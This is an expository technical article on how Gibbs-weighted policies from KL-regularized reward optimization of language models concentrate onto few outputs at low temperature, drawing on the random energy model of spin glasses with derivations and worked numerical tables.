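# Condensation of Boltzmann-weighted distributions onto a few outputs at low temperature

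## What are Boltzmann weights, and why does a KL-regularized policy have them?

A Boltzmann-weighted distribution gives each outcome a probability proportional to the exponential of its score divided by a temperature T. Ludwig Boltzmann formulated it in 1868 while studying gases in thermal equilibrium, and Josiah Willard Gibbs gave it its modern general form in 1902, so it is also called the Gibbs distribution. In physics, the outcomes are the states of a system and the score is minus the energy, so a state with energy E has weight exp(−E/T), in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. The weights are nearly equal at high temperature, while at low temperature the low-energy states have most of the probability.

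In some systems the change between these two regimes is abrupt. Below a positive critical temperature, a handful of states out of an enormous number hold a finite share of the total weight. Physicists call this condensation, or freezing. The simplest model that shows it is the random energy model, in which every state has an independent random energy.

The same exponential formula appears in language model training. Developers commonly train a model to earn a high reward while staying close to the starting model. The exact solution to this problem is a Boltzmann-weighted distribution over the model's possible outputs, with reward in place of negative energy. The physics therefore suggests how a model's outputs will change as the pull towards the starting model weakens.

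### The objective

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output y, where y is a whole sequence of tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs, a reward function r(y) scores them, and training shifts probability towards outputs with higher scores. The score may come from a second model fitted to human preferences or from an automatic checker. It is usually a proxy reward, meaning that it is used in place of something people actually value and may not match it.

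Write q(y) for the probability of y under the reference model, the model before reward optimization, and p(y) for its probability under any other candidate distribution. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a candidate a policy. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p has moved from q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y)/q(y)]

The sum runs over all outputs, and with the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order of p and q matters. The KL-regularized objective is then

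expected reward − T · KL(p ‖ q)

where T, the KL penalty coefficient, sets how much reward a nat of departure from the reference model has to earn. T is the temperature. Machine-learning papers usually write it as β, whereas physicists use β for 1/T, so this reference writes T everywhere, including where it describes papers that write β.

The KL penalty keeps the text fluent and also stops the optimal policy from putting all its probability on one output. Without the penalty, expected reward is highest when the policy always produces the best-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They distinguish it from poor exploration and a badly chosen reward, because the optimum would still be a single text even if training sampled every sequence evenly and the reward captured human preferences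 perfectly.

### Deriving the Gibbs policy

With the penalty in place the best policy has a closed form. The shortest proof, which Dymetman (2026) uses in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the answer and checks it. Define

g(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/T) / Z, with Z = Σ q(y) exp(r(y)/T)

This is the Gibbs policy. The normalizing constant Z, which physicists call the partition function, is the average of exp(r/T) over outputs drawn from the reference model. It is finite whenever the reward has an upper bound. Now write out the KL divergence from an arbitrary policy p to g:

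KL(p ‖ g) = KL(p ‖ q) − (expected reward)/T + ln Z

Multiplying by T and rearranging gives

expected reward − T · KL(p ‖ q) = T · [ln Z − KL(p ‖ g)]

The left side is the objective. On the right, ln Z does not depend on p, and KL(p ‖ g) is never negative. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Information Theory* proves the latter from Jensen's inequality. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so the average of ln(g/p) under p is at most ln 1 = 0. The objective therefore reaches its maximum, T ln Z, exactly when p = g. Any other policy falls short by T KL(p ‖ g).

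Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, stress that the Gibbs form follows from the objective, whether a developer optimizes it with PPO, GRPO or DPO (three common training methods). The result is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it through statistical physics, control theory and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

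The link to physics is closest when the reference model q is uniform over M outputs. Then KL(p ‖ q) = ln M − H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) is the entropy of p. Up to a constant, the objective becomes expected reward plus T times entropy. If energy is defined as minus reward, maximizing this objective is the same as minimizing expected energy minus T times entropy, which is the free energy of a physical system. A real reference model is very far from uniform, which is one of the main reasons the physics needs adjusting before it applies.

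A trained model may not reach the Gibbs policy g, and how close it comes is an empirical question. By the identity, the best policy a network can represent is the one with the smallest KL(p ‖ g). Computing the KL divergence over all sequences is infeasible, so algorithms estimate it from samples, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that several common ways of using the estimate give biased gradients. One of them, which puts the plain log-ratio estimate directly into the loss, contributes a gradient that averages to zero, as if there were no penalty. Some developers drop the penalty on purpose, and then, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes, the equivalence with a reward-tilted reference model no longer holds.

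### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak and colleagues interpret the identity to mean that maximizing the objective is the same as matching a target distribution, g, which looks like a Bayesian posterior. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/T) is the evidence in favour of y, and g is the result of updating the prior on that evidence. In their appendix, they assume rewards are never positive, so that exp(r) can be an actual likelihood, the probability that an output counts as optimal. For general rewards the factor is not a true likelihood, so *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes a generalized Bayes update with a pseudo-likelihood.

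On this view, the penalty prevents distribution collapse because a posterior keeps some of the spread of its prior. That seems right at a fixed, moderate temperature, but at a low temperature the posterior can still be extremely narrow. Since exp(r/T) is exp(r) raised to the power 1/T, lowering T from 1 to 0.01 has the same effect as updating on the same evidence a hundred times instead of once. Korbak and colleagues concede that their perspective offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters, and T is the hyperparameter that determines whether the distribution collapses.

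The repeated updating can also happen by accident, because some training runs replace the reference model with the current model after each round. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, point out that if every round reaches its optimum, the reweightings multiply, so m rounds at temperature T give the Gibbs policy of the original reference model at temperature T/m. The temperature relative to the original model therefore falls with each round, even if the developer never changes the KL coefficient.

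### Odds between outputs

Z is out of reach for a language model, since it involves every possible sequence. It cancels, however, in the ratio of two probabilities:

g(a)/g(b) = [q(a)/q(b)] · exp[(r(a) − r(b))/T]

Under the Gibbs policy, the odds between two outputs are their reference odds times the exponential of their reward difference divided by the KL coefficient. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) build most of their analysis in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this formula. If two outputs are equally probable under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a coefficient of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, makes the better one e^100 (more than 10^43) times as probable as the other.

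When the higher-reward output is the rarer one under the reference model, reward and reference odds pull in opposite directions, and there is one temperature at which the two outputs are equally probable:

T = [r(a) − r(b)] / [ln q(b) − ln q(a)]

GX-Chen and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with two good regions, which had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. According to the formula, the preference should switch at T ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation it did switch between T = 0.15 and T = 0.10.

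Suppose the reference model has only three possible outputs. It usually gives a dull answer A, sometimes a good answer B, and rarely a slightly better answer C.

| Output | Reward | Reference probability | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.784 | 0.0009 | 3 × 10⁻⁴² |
| B | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.193 | 0.767 | 0.0004 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.232 | 0.9996 |

At T = 1 the policy still resembles the reference model. At T = 0.1 answer A has almost no probability, and B is the most likely answer because C's extra 0.1 of reward does not yet make up for C being nine times rarer than B under the reference model. B and C are equally likely at T = 0.1/ln 9 ≈ 0.046. At T = 0.01 almost all the probability is on C.

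A KL-regularized optimum can collapse in practice even though it assigns non-zero probability to everything the reference model does. For example, the entry for A is 3 × 10⁻⁴², so nobody will ever draw that output. Defences of the penalty sometimes argue that non-zero probabilities rule out collapse, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a corollary that draws this conclusion, which is too strong.

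### Measuring how concentrated a policy is

Whether a distribution has collapsed is therefore a question of degree, and it needs a number. Entropy is the usual one. *Introduction to Information Theory* describes it as roughly the logarithm of the number of typical values, so exp(H) is a count of outputs in effective use. The other measure, and the more useful one here, is the participation ratio

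Y = Σ g(y)²

which is the chance that two independent draws give the same output. Its inverse, 1/Y, is also an effective number of outputs. For M equally probable outputs both counts equal M.

They can differ greatly in other cases. If one output has probability one half and a million others share the remaining half evenly, exp(H) is about 2,000, while 1/Y is about 4. The long tail raises the entropy but barely affects the participation ratio, which depends mostly on the heavy output. Condensation means that a few outputs hold a finite share of the weight, however the rest is distributed, so Y is the natural way to measure it. Y stays near zero while the weight is widely spread and rises clearly above zero once a few outputs dominate.

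Lowering T can increase diversity before reducing it. In the three-output example, 1/Y rises from 1.22 for the reference model to 1.53 at T = 1 and 1.56 at T = 0.1, then falls to 1.001 at T = 0.01. The reference model already concentrates probability on A, so a mild push towards reward spreads the probability out, and a stronger push concentrates it on C.

### The price of a single output

The surprisal of an output is −ln q(y), minus the natural logarithm of its probability under the reference model. It is also exactly what a complete collapse onto that output costs. If p puts all its probability on y, the sum in KL(p ‖ q) has a single term, 1 · ln(1/q(y)), and the objective comes to

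r(y) − T · surprisal(y)

A policy that always gives the same output incurs a penalty of T times that output's surprisal, so rarer outputs incur larger penalties. C has a surprisal of 4.6 nats and B of 2.4. At T = 0.1, always answering C scores 1 − 0.46 = 0.54 and always answering B scores 0.9 − 0.24 = 0.66, while the Gibbs policy, which mixes them, scores T ln Z = 0.69. Surprisals are much larger for real text. A 200-token answer in which each token had probability one half has a surprisal of 200 ln 2, or about 139 nats, so the penalty for always giving this answer would be nearly 14 units of reward at T = 0.1 and 0.14 at T = 0.001.

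Surprisal also affects how suddenly one output overtakes another as the temperature falls. The log-odds between two outputs are the reward difference over T, minus the difference in surprisal. The surprisals of B and C differ by only 2.2 nats, and the temperature has to fall from infinity to about 0.023 for the odds to go from 9-to-1 against C to 9-to-1 in its favour. If the surprisals differed by 100 nats, as they easily can for long outputs, a comparable reversal would take a temperature change of only about 5 per cent.

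### Why the zero-temperature limit settles little

Any finite set of outputs with a unique best member concentrates on that member as T goes to zero, provided the reference model gives it some probability. (If several outputs tie for best, as they do under pass/fail rewards, they share the weight in their reference proportions.) *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a lower bound on the speed. Let Δ be the gap between the best and second-best rewards and q the reference probability of the best output. Then the Gibbs policy gives the best output a probability of at least

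q / [q + (1 − q) exp(−Δ/T)]

Solving for T shows that the best output has at least 99 per cent of the weight once T is below Δ divided by ln[99(1 − q)/q]. For C this threshold is about 0.011, in line with the table. For a best output with a surprisal of 139 nats and the same gap of 0.1, it is about 0.0007. The gap also tends to shrink as the number of outputs grows. Among an enormous number of candidates, the top two rewards may differ so little that the guarantee applies only at temperatures lower than anyone would use.

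This bound is a worst case. It assumes that every other output scores just below the best one, when most score far lower, and it requires a single output to dominate. A few outputs could together hold most of the weight at a much higher temperature. A finite set of outputs has no strictly sharp threshold, because each probability is a smooth function of T for T > 0. The transition can become sharp only as the number of outputs grows and the temperature range over which it occurs narrows. The remaining questions are whether the distribution collapses onto a few outputs well before T reaches zero, whether it does so sharply, and whether the reference model and the distribution of rewards are enough to predict the temperature at which this happens, without knowing which output is best.

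## Why do random energies freeze at a temperature above zero?

The random energy model (REM) is the simplest system in which one can calculate a positive freezing temperature. It has M states, and the reference distribution is uniform over them. Each state's reward is an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. These draws happen once, and afterwards only the temperature varies. When M is large, the weight collapses onto a few states at

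T_c = s / √(2 ln M)

The formula depends on the number of states and the spread of the rewards, but not on which state is best. We can derive it just by counting how many states have each level of reward.

### A spin glass simple enough to solve

The physicist Bernard Derrida introduced the model in 1980 as a simplified spin glass, a magnetic material in which the interactions between atoms are random. Each atom has a magnetic moment, or spin. Some pairs of spins have lower energy when they point the same way, and others when they point opposite ways. If each of N spins points either up or down, the material has 2^N configurations, each with its own energy.

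In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a spin-glass model in which every pair of spins interacts, but their solution had a negative entropy at low temperatures, which is impossible for discrete configurations. In 1979 Giorgio Parisi found a scheme that gave the right free energy. Derrida and Mottishaw (2024) recount in *Generalizations of Parisi's replica symmetry breaking and overlaps in random energy models* that the scheme relied on unconventional mathematics, such as matrices of non-integer size, and that its physical interpretation took several more years. A model with a similar transition that was solvable by ordinary means was therefore valuable.

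In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the energy of a single configuration has a Gaussian distribution over the random choice of interactions. The energies of two configurations are correlated if the configurations share many spins, and independent if they agree on exactly half. Derrida (1980), in *The Random Energy Model*, kept the Gaussian distribution and dropped the correlations. He called this a crude approximation to more realistic models.

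The REM is also the exact limit of the p-spin models as p grows. In a p-spin model, the energy is a sum of random interactions among groups of p spins, and p = 2 is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick case. Let q be the overlap between two configurations, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they agree on half their spins. For large N, the correlation between their energies is q^p. At an overlap of 0.9, it is 0.81 for p = 2 but only about 0.005 for p = 50. As p grows, the correlation disappears for any two configurations with an overlap below 1, which leaves the REM. Derrida argued for this limit in papers of 1980 and 1981, and David Gross and Marc Mézard later obtained the same solution with Parisi's method. Derrida also used the independent-energy approximation to estimate the lowest energies of spin glasses with short-range interactions, and came within 10 per cent of the true values.

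### Counting the states

The expected number of states with a reward near r is roughly

M exp(−r²/(2s²))

where "roughly" means up to factors that change slowly compared with the exponential. The logarithm of this number is ln M − r²/(2s²), which falls to zero at r = s√(2 ln M). Call this reward the edge. Below the edge the expected number of states at each level is large, and the actual number is close to it. Beyond the edge the expected number is less than one, and almost every set of rewards has no state there at all.

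For a million states with s = 1, the edge is at 5.26. On average, about 32 states have a reward above 4 and 0.29 have one above 5, while only about one set of a million states in a thousand contains a reward above 6. *The Random Energy Model* (Malatesta, 2025) makes the argument precise with two inequalities. Markov's inequality shows that the region beyond the edge is almost surely empty when M is large, and Chebyshev's shows that the relative error in the count vanishes inside the edge.

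The Gibbs policy multiplies each state by exp(r/T). Going up in reward, the number of states falls while the weight of each one rises, and the total weight at reward r is proportional to the product of the two. Completing the square gives

exp(−r²/(2s²)) · exp(r/T) = exp(s²/(2T²)) · exp(−(r − s²/T)²/(2s²))

The weight therefore forms a Gaussian bell curve of the same width as the distribution of rewards, with its centre moved from 0 to s²/T. Lowering the temperature slides the bell towards higher rewards, where there are fewer states. Putting r = s²/T into the count shows that about

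M exp(−s²/(2T²))

states remain at the centre of the bell. This number reaches one when s²/(2T²) = ln M, which gives the formula for T_c. At that temperature, the centre of the bell is exactly at the edge. If the temperature falls further, the centre moves into a region with no states. The weight cannot follow it, so it stays at the edge, on the few states with the highest rewards.

Derrida explains the same step using slopes. The weight peaks where the logarithm of the count falls at a rate of 1/T per unit of reward. At the edge, where the count runs out, this rate is finite, and T_c is its inverse. Freezing above zero temperature therefore depends on the rate being finite there.

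Not every large system has this property. Suppose each state is a sequence of N coin flips and the reward is the number of heads. Under the Gibbs policy, each flip independently comes up heads with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/T)), so the entropy is N times the entropy of one flip, which declines smoothly as T falls and reaches zero only at T = 0. Only one sequence has N heads, but N sequences have one head fewer, N(N − 1)/2 have two fewer, and so on. For large N, the slope of the count at the edge has no upper limit. In the REM, the highest rewards belong to scattered states, and the count rises much more gradually below them.

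Physicists usually write the model with M = 2^N states and let the variance of the energy grow with N. Derrida's variance is NJ²/2, where J sets the strength of the interactions. Then s = J√(N/2) and ln M = N ln 2, and the general formula becomes

T_c = J / (2√(ln 2)) ≈ 0.60 J

Other authors scale the energies differently. Malatesta uses a variance of NJ, which gives T_c = √(J/(2 ln 2)), and *Disordered statistical physics in low dimensions* (2017) sets the variance to 2 ln M so that T_c is exactly 1. All of these choices make the variance proportional to ln M, so N drops out and the critical temperature stays fixed as the system grows. If s is fixed instead, T_c falls very slowly as states are added, from 0.19 for a million states to 0.13 for a trillion.

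The argument depends on the Gaussian only for the count of states at each reward. Jana and Rao, in *Large deviations and random energy models*, do the same calculation for a wide class of distributions. The count for each distribution determines its critical temperature, if it has one.

### Both sides of the critical temperature

The position of the bell determines all the other quantities. To leading order for large M, they are:

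| Quantity | Above T_c | Below T_c |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | s²/T | s√(2 ln M) |
| Entropy | ln M − s²/(2T²) | 0 |
| KL divergence from the uniform distribution | s²/(2T²) | ln M |
| Free energy | −T ln M − s²/(2T) | −s√(2 ln M) |
| Best value of the KL-regularized objective | s²/(2T) | s√(2 ln M) − T ln M |

The free energy is minus the mean reward, minus T times the entropy, and the best value of the objective is T ln Z. (Physicists define Z as the sum of exp(r/T) over the states instead of the average. The sum is M times as large, so the last two rows differ by T ln M, apart from the sign.) Below T_c, the best value of the objective is the best reward minus T times the surprisal of one state. A policy that always produces the best output achieves this value, so to leading order, spreading the probability over more than one state gains nothing.

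An entropy of zero means that the logarithm of the number of states in use is negligible compared with ln M, so more than one state can still have weight. *Finite size corrections in the random energy model and the replica approach* (2014) notes that the gaps between the lowest few energies stay of order one however large the system is. Several of the lowest-energy states therefore share the weight, in proportions that vary from one set of rewards to another.

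The entropy above T_c is ln M · [1 − (T_c/T)²], so the number of states in use is M^(1 − (T_c/T)²). At twice the critical temperature the entropy is three quarters of ln M, and at 1.1 times T_c it is only 17 per cent. It falls to zero linearly as T approaches T_c, without a jump. *Disordered statistical physics in low dimensions* calls this loss of all the entropy at a positive temperature an entropy crisis, and describes it as the key signature of disordered systems.

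The mean reward is also continuous at T_c, but its rate of change jumps. As the temperature falls toward T_c, the mean reward rises at a rate of s²/T² per unit of temperature, which reaches 2 ln M at T_c. Below T_c, the rate is zero. This rate is the specific heat, and a jump in it marks what Malatesta calls a second-order transition. *The Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm applied to random optimization problems* (2012) explains the name "condensation" as the passage from a distribution spread over exponentially many configurations to one on a much smaller number.

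With a million states and s = 1, T_c is about 0.19. At T = 0.5, the mean reward is 2 and the policy is spread over about 135,000 states. At T = 0.25, the formulas give a mean reward of 4 and about 335 states, which is 99.75 per cent fewer. This temperature is still above the transition, and no single state has much of the weight. Lowering the temperature by about a quarter more, to T_c, leaves only a handful of states.

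These numbers are exponentials of the entropy. The participation ratio gives a lower count: at T = 0.5, 1/Y is about 18,000.

### The critical temperature as a KL divergence

The formula for T_c combines s, M and T, but the condition behind it involves only two numbers. Above T_c, the KL divergence of the Gibbs policy from the uniform distribution is the mean reward over T minus ln Z, or

s²/T² − s²/(2T²) = s²/(2T²)

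At T_c this equals ln M exactly, which is the largest KL divergence from the uniform distribution that a distribution over M states can have. A distribution has this maximum divergence when all its probability is on one state. In the limit of large M, the system freezes when its KL divergence reaches this maximum.

Writing the mean reward in terms of the KL divergence removes the temperature altogether:

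mean reward = s · √(2 · KL)

In the example, a mean reward of 2 takes 2 nats, and doubling the mean reward to 4 takes 8 nats. Reaching the edge at 5.26 takes 13.8 nats, which is ln 1,000,000, and the mean reward can't rise beyond that.

The same threshold appears outside physics in importance sampling, which estimates averages under one distribution by weighting samples from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that about exp(KL) samples are needed, where KL is the divergence of the target distribution from the sampled one. This number is necessary and sufficient when, under the target, the logarithm of the weight varies little compared with the KL.

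In the REM, the M rewards are samples from a Gaussian centred at 0, and the target is the Gaussian centred at s²/T. The KL divergence between the two is s²/(2T²), so M samples are enough to represent the target only when T is above T_c. The theorem does not assume Gaussian rewards, which suggests that comparing the KL divergence with ln M is a more general test for condensation than the formula for T_c.

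### Why averaging Z gives the wrong answer

There is a tempting shortcut to the free energy. Z depends on the particular rewards, but its average over all possible sets of rewards is easy to compute, since each term is an average of exp(r/T) over a Gaussian:

average of Z = exp(s²/(2T²))

This holds at every temperature. Taking the logarithm gives the correct result above T_c but no transition, so the result must be wrong below T_c.

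At T = 0.1 in the million-state example, the shortcut gives s²/(2T) = 5.0 as the best value of the objective. But the objective can never exceed the best reward, which averages about 4.86 for a million Gaussian draws, and a typical set of rewards gives an objective of only about 3.5. The shortcut also gives an entropy of 13.8 − 50 = −36 nats, which would mean far less than one state. This is the same kind of failure as the negative entropy in Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's solution.

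The error comes from sets of rewards that practically never occur. At T = 0.1 the bell is centred at a reward of 10, and only about one in 10^17 sets of a million draws contains a reward that high. When one does, exp(r/T) is so large that these sets still account for most of the average. Gardner and Derrida (1989) derived the whole distribution of Z in *The probability distribution of the partition function of the random energy model*. Below T_c, most values of Z lie near a typical value, but the average is determined by a tail of values that are larger by a factor exponential in N. Anyone who trains a model on one reward function has only one set of rewards and should expect the typical value. The right quantity to average is therefore ln Z, which the rare sets barely affect.

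Chen and Koehler (2025), in *Rigorous REM solution and Concentration*, turn this reasoning into a short proof. Jensen's inequality gives the average of ln Z an upper bound of s²/(2T²) at any temperature. Below T_c they also use the fact that ln Z grows with 1/T at a rate equal to the mean reward, which cannot exceed the best reward, so ln Z can grow at most linearly in 1/T there. For the lower bound, below T_c they keep only the best state, and above T_c only the states near the centre of the bell. The bounds agree to leading order. They also show that the variance of ln Z is at most s²/T², so the objective, T ln Z, typically differs from its average by no more than about s. That average grows in proportion to s√(ln M) if T/T_c stays fixed, so for large M nearly all sets of rewards give almost the same value.

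Higher moments of Z stop reflecting its typical value at higher temperatures. Derrida found that the average of Z^n changes its behaviour at √n times T_c. As the temperature falls, the variance of Z therefore becomes much larger than the square of its mean at about 1.41 T_c, before the system freezes. The million-state example at T = 0.25 is between T_c and 1.41 T_c. The standard deviation of Z across sets of rewards is about three times its mean, even though a typical Z is only about 15 per cent below the mean. A large variance in Z is therefore not evidence of condensation. Chatterjee and Diaconis similarly object that a sample size chosen from the variance is often much larger than importance sampling needs.

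### How sharp the transition is

The corner at T_c appears only in the limit where M goes to infinity at fixed T/T_c, with the entropy or free energy divided by ln M. Olivieri and Picco (1984) proved in *On the Existence of Thermodynamics for the Random Energy Model* that the free energy then converges at every temperature to the formulas above, for almost every set of rewards.

The width of the bell determines how much the corner is rounded at finite M. The bell has a standard deviation of s, so its upper part starts to pass the edge when its centre is still about s below the edge. This happens at a temperature above T_c by a fraction of roughly 1/√(2 ln M). For a million states the fraction is 19 per cent, so the transition is gradual between about T = 0.23 and T = 0.19, with some further rounding below that. Narrowing the fraction to 1 per cent would require e^5000 states, a number with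 more than 2,000 digits. *On the critical weight statistics of the Random Energy Model* describes how the entropy near T_c depends on system size within this window.

The free energy per spin converges to its limit much faster above T_c than below it. Olivieri and Picco show that the error is exponentially small in N above T_c, whereas below T_c it is of order (ln N)/N, as Derrida had calculated. Above T_c, the free energy depends on very many states, whose fluctuations cancel, while below T_c it depends on the best few rewards, which the formula for the edge overestimates.

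The leading-order edge for a million states is at 5.26, but the expected best reward is about 4.86. Most of the difference comes from the slowly varying factors that the count left out. With these included, the most likely best reward is lower than the edge by about

s · (ln ln M + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln M))

which is 0.49 here, and the average is about 0.1 higher than the most likely value. The correction shrinks very slowly relative to the edge. With 10^100 states, the expected best reward is still 0.7 per cent short.

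The same correction affects the policy somewhat above T_c. At T = 0.2, the formula s²/T gives a mean reward of 5, above the best reward in a typical set, while the actual mean is roughly 4.3. At T = 0.25, the actual mean is about 3.8 instead of the formula's 4, because part of the bell lies where there are no states. At T = 0.5, the formula is accurate. Malatesta's simulation of 2^18 states (about a quarter of a million) averages 30 sets of rewards and reproduces the shape of the theoretical free-energy curve, including the flat part below T_c. For a system of that size, the best reward averages about 8 per cent below the leading-order edge.

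## How few outputs hold the weight below the critical temperature, and are they always the same ones?

Below T_c, the number of outputs that share the weight depends on the individual rewards near the top. Averaged over sets of rewards, the probability that two draws from the policy are the same output is 1 − T/T_c. This probability varies from one set of rewards to another, however large M is, and small changes in the rewards change which outputs hold the weight.

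### The best rewards

Consider a reward at a distance x below the edge, s√(2 ln M). Expanding the square in the Gaussian gives

exp(−(edge − x)²/(2s²)) = (1/M) · exp(x/T_c) · exp(−x²/(2s²))

The last factor is close to 1 when x is much smaller than s. Near the top, the density of rewards therefore grows exponentially as reward decreases, by a factor of e for every drop of T_c. Temperature and reward have the same units, so T_c is also the natural scale for differences between the best rewards.

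Each of the M outputs has a tiny chance of landing in any given short interval near the top, and the outputs are independent. The number in each interval therefore follows a Poisson distribution, and the numbers in separate intervals are independent. Such a scatter of points is a Poisson process. Let L be the level above which there is one reward on average. It is lower than the leading-order edge by the correction given earlier, which puts it at 4.77 for a million states with s = 1. The expected number of rewards above L − x is then

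exp(x/T_c)

The chance that no reward exceeds L + y is exp(−exp(−y/T_c)). This is the Gumbel distribution, which Malatesta derives for the lowest energy.

Kratz and Picco (2004) show in *A representation of Gibbs measure for the random energy model* that the gap between the outputs ranked j and j + 1 has an exponential distribution with mean T_c/j, independently of the other gaps. On average, the best output therefore leads the second by T_c, the second leads the third by T_c/2, and the hundredth is only about 5.2 T_c behind the best.

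When M is finite, the exponential law is accurate only near the highest rewards. For a million states, it gives an expected count of 1 reward above 4.77 and 56 above 4, while the Gaussian gives 0.94 and 32. Because fewer rewards lie close to the maximum, the policy for a million states is somewhat more concentrated than the following formulas predict, since they are limits for large M.

### From rewards to shares

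Give each output the weight u = exp((r − L)/T), and write m = T/T_c. A weight above v requires a reward above L + T ln v, so the expected number of outputs with a weight above v is

v^(−m)

The weights follow a power law. Outputs with weights below 1 contribute m/(1 − m) in total on average, which is finite only if m is below 1. Below T_c, the poorer outputs therefore have a limited total weight despite their enormous number, and the few best ones keep a finite share. As T rises to T_c, the total weight of the poorer outputs grows without limit and far exceeds that of the best ones. Derrida and Mottishaw make the same connection, showing that Z below T_c behaves like a sum of independent variables with a heavy-tailed distribution.

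The probability of an output under the Gibbs policy is its share of the total weight, w = u/(u + S), where S is the weight of all the others. In a Poisson process, the presence of one point has no effect on the rest, so S is independent of u. The density of u is m u^(−m−1), and inverting the formula for w gives u = Sw/(1 − w). Changing variables from u to w turns the density into

m S^(−m) · w^(−m−1) (1 − w)^(m−1)

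Averaging over S changes only the constant in front. Since the shares must add up to 1, the constant follows from a standard integral, and the density of shares is

P(w) = w^(−m−1) (1 − w)^(m−1) / (Γ(m) Γ(1 − m))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. P(w) dw is the expected number of outputs with a probability between w and w + dw. The participation ratio Y is the sum of squared shares, so its average is the integral of w² P(w), which comes to

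average Y = 1 − m = 1 − T/T_c

### A few large shares and an unlimited number of tiny ones

Integrating P(w) from a to 1 gives the expected number of outputs with a probability above a:

[sin(πm)/(πm)] · ((1 − a)/a)^m

At most one output can have more than half the probability, so at a = ½ this number is also the chance that such an output exists.

| T/T_c | Average Y | Standard deviation of Y | Chance that one output has over half the probability | Average number of outputs above 1% | Average combined share of outputs below 1% |
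|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 11% | 6.8 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 64% | 6.3 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 98% | 1.6 | 0.2% |

The number of outputs that each have more than 1 per cent of the probability is nearly the same at 0.9 T_c as at 0.5 T_c. The remaining outputs together have most of the probability at 0.9 T_c, but only about 6 per cent at 0.5 T_c.

The expected number of outputs whose share of the weight exceeds a grows without limit as a goes to zero, at every temperature below T_c. Kratz and Picco prove that no fixed number of outputs accounts for all the weight, even in the limit of large M, but that slightly more than ln M of the best outputs account for all but a vanishing part. Far down the ranking, the share of the output ranked j falls roughly as j^(−T_c/T). The total share of all outputs below rank k therefore falls as 1/k at half the critical temperature,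 but only as k^(−1/9) at 0.9 T_c, so a handful of outputs hold most of the weight well below T_c but not just below it.

Probability theorists call the distribution of these shares the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution PD(m, 0). In *Limit theorems associated with the Pitman-Yor process*, Feng, Gao and Zhou (2016) define it by repeated division. The first share is a random fraction of the whole, the second is a random fraction of what remains, and so on. The shares are then sorted by size. The i-th fraction has a Beta(1 − m, im) distribution.

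This construction also describes sampling. The first fraction is the probability of the first output drawn from the policy, the second corresponds to the next new output drawn, and so on. At half the critical temperature, the probability of the first output drawn has a U-shaped distribution, symmetric about one half. This probability is above 0.9 about 20 per cent of the time and below 0.1 equally often.

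The energy gap between the best and second-best outputs is T_c times an exponential variable with mean 1. The ratio of the second-best output's probability to the best one's is therefore below x with probability x^m, where m = T/T_c. The median ratio is 0.46 at 0.9 T_c, 0.25 at 0.5 T_c and 0.001 at 0.1 T_c.

Condensation begins gradually. A limit theorem in the paper by Feng and colleagues implies that just below T_c, the largest share of the probability is about (1 − m) divided by an exponential variable with mean 1, so at 0.99 T_c the best output typically has between 1 and 2 per cent. The average of Y at this temperature is 0.01, but most of that average comes from the roughly 1 in 100 sets of rewards for which a single output has more than half the probability.

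### Y stays random however large M is

Y does not settle to a typical value as M grows, although the best value of the KL-regularized objective does. Y depends on the gaps between the few best rewards, divided by T, and the distribution of these ratios depends only on T/T_c. Adding more outputs raises the best rewards without making the gaps more regular.

The variance of Y follows from a sampling argument. Y² is the chance that, in four independent draws, the first two match each other and the last two match each other. Either all four draws are the same output, which has an average probability of (1 − m)(2 − m)(3 − m)/6, or the two pairs are different outputs, which has an average probability of m(1 − m)²/6. Adding these and subtracting the square of the average gives

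variance of Y = (1 − m)(3 − 2m)/3 − (1 − m)² = m(1 − m)/3

The average of Y² agrees with the one in Derrida and Mottishaw's 2024 paper, and their 2021 paper, *One step replica symmetry breaking and overlaps between two temperatures*, gives the variance of Y. The variance is largest at half the critical temperature, where it equals 1/12. At that temperature, Y has the same mean and variance as a number chosen uniformly between 0 and 1.

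Physicists first found these fluctuations in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model using Parisi's scheme. Derrida and Toulouse (1985), in *Sample to sample fluctuations in the random energy model*, derived the distribution of Y without that scheme and showed that this distribution depends only on the average of Y. Mézard, Parisi and Virasoro (1985) showed that the groups of configurations that dominate a mean-field spin glass at low temperature have independent free energies with an exponential distribution. Their shares of the weight therefore follow the same distribution as in the random energy model, even though these systems are much more complicated.

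Two systems with the same M, s and T can behave very differently. At half the critical temperature, about one set of rewards in five gives a policy with more than 90 per cent of its probability on one output, while in more than a third of sets no output has even half. These cases differ only in a few gaps between the highest rewards, so the overall distribution of rewards does not distinguish them.

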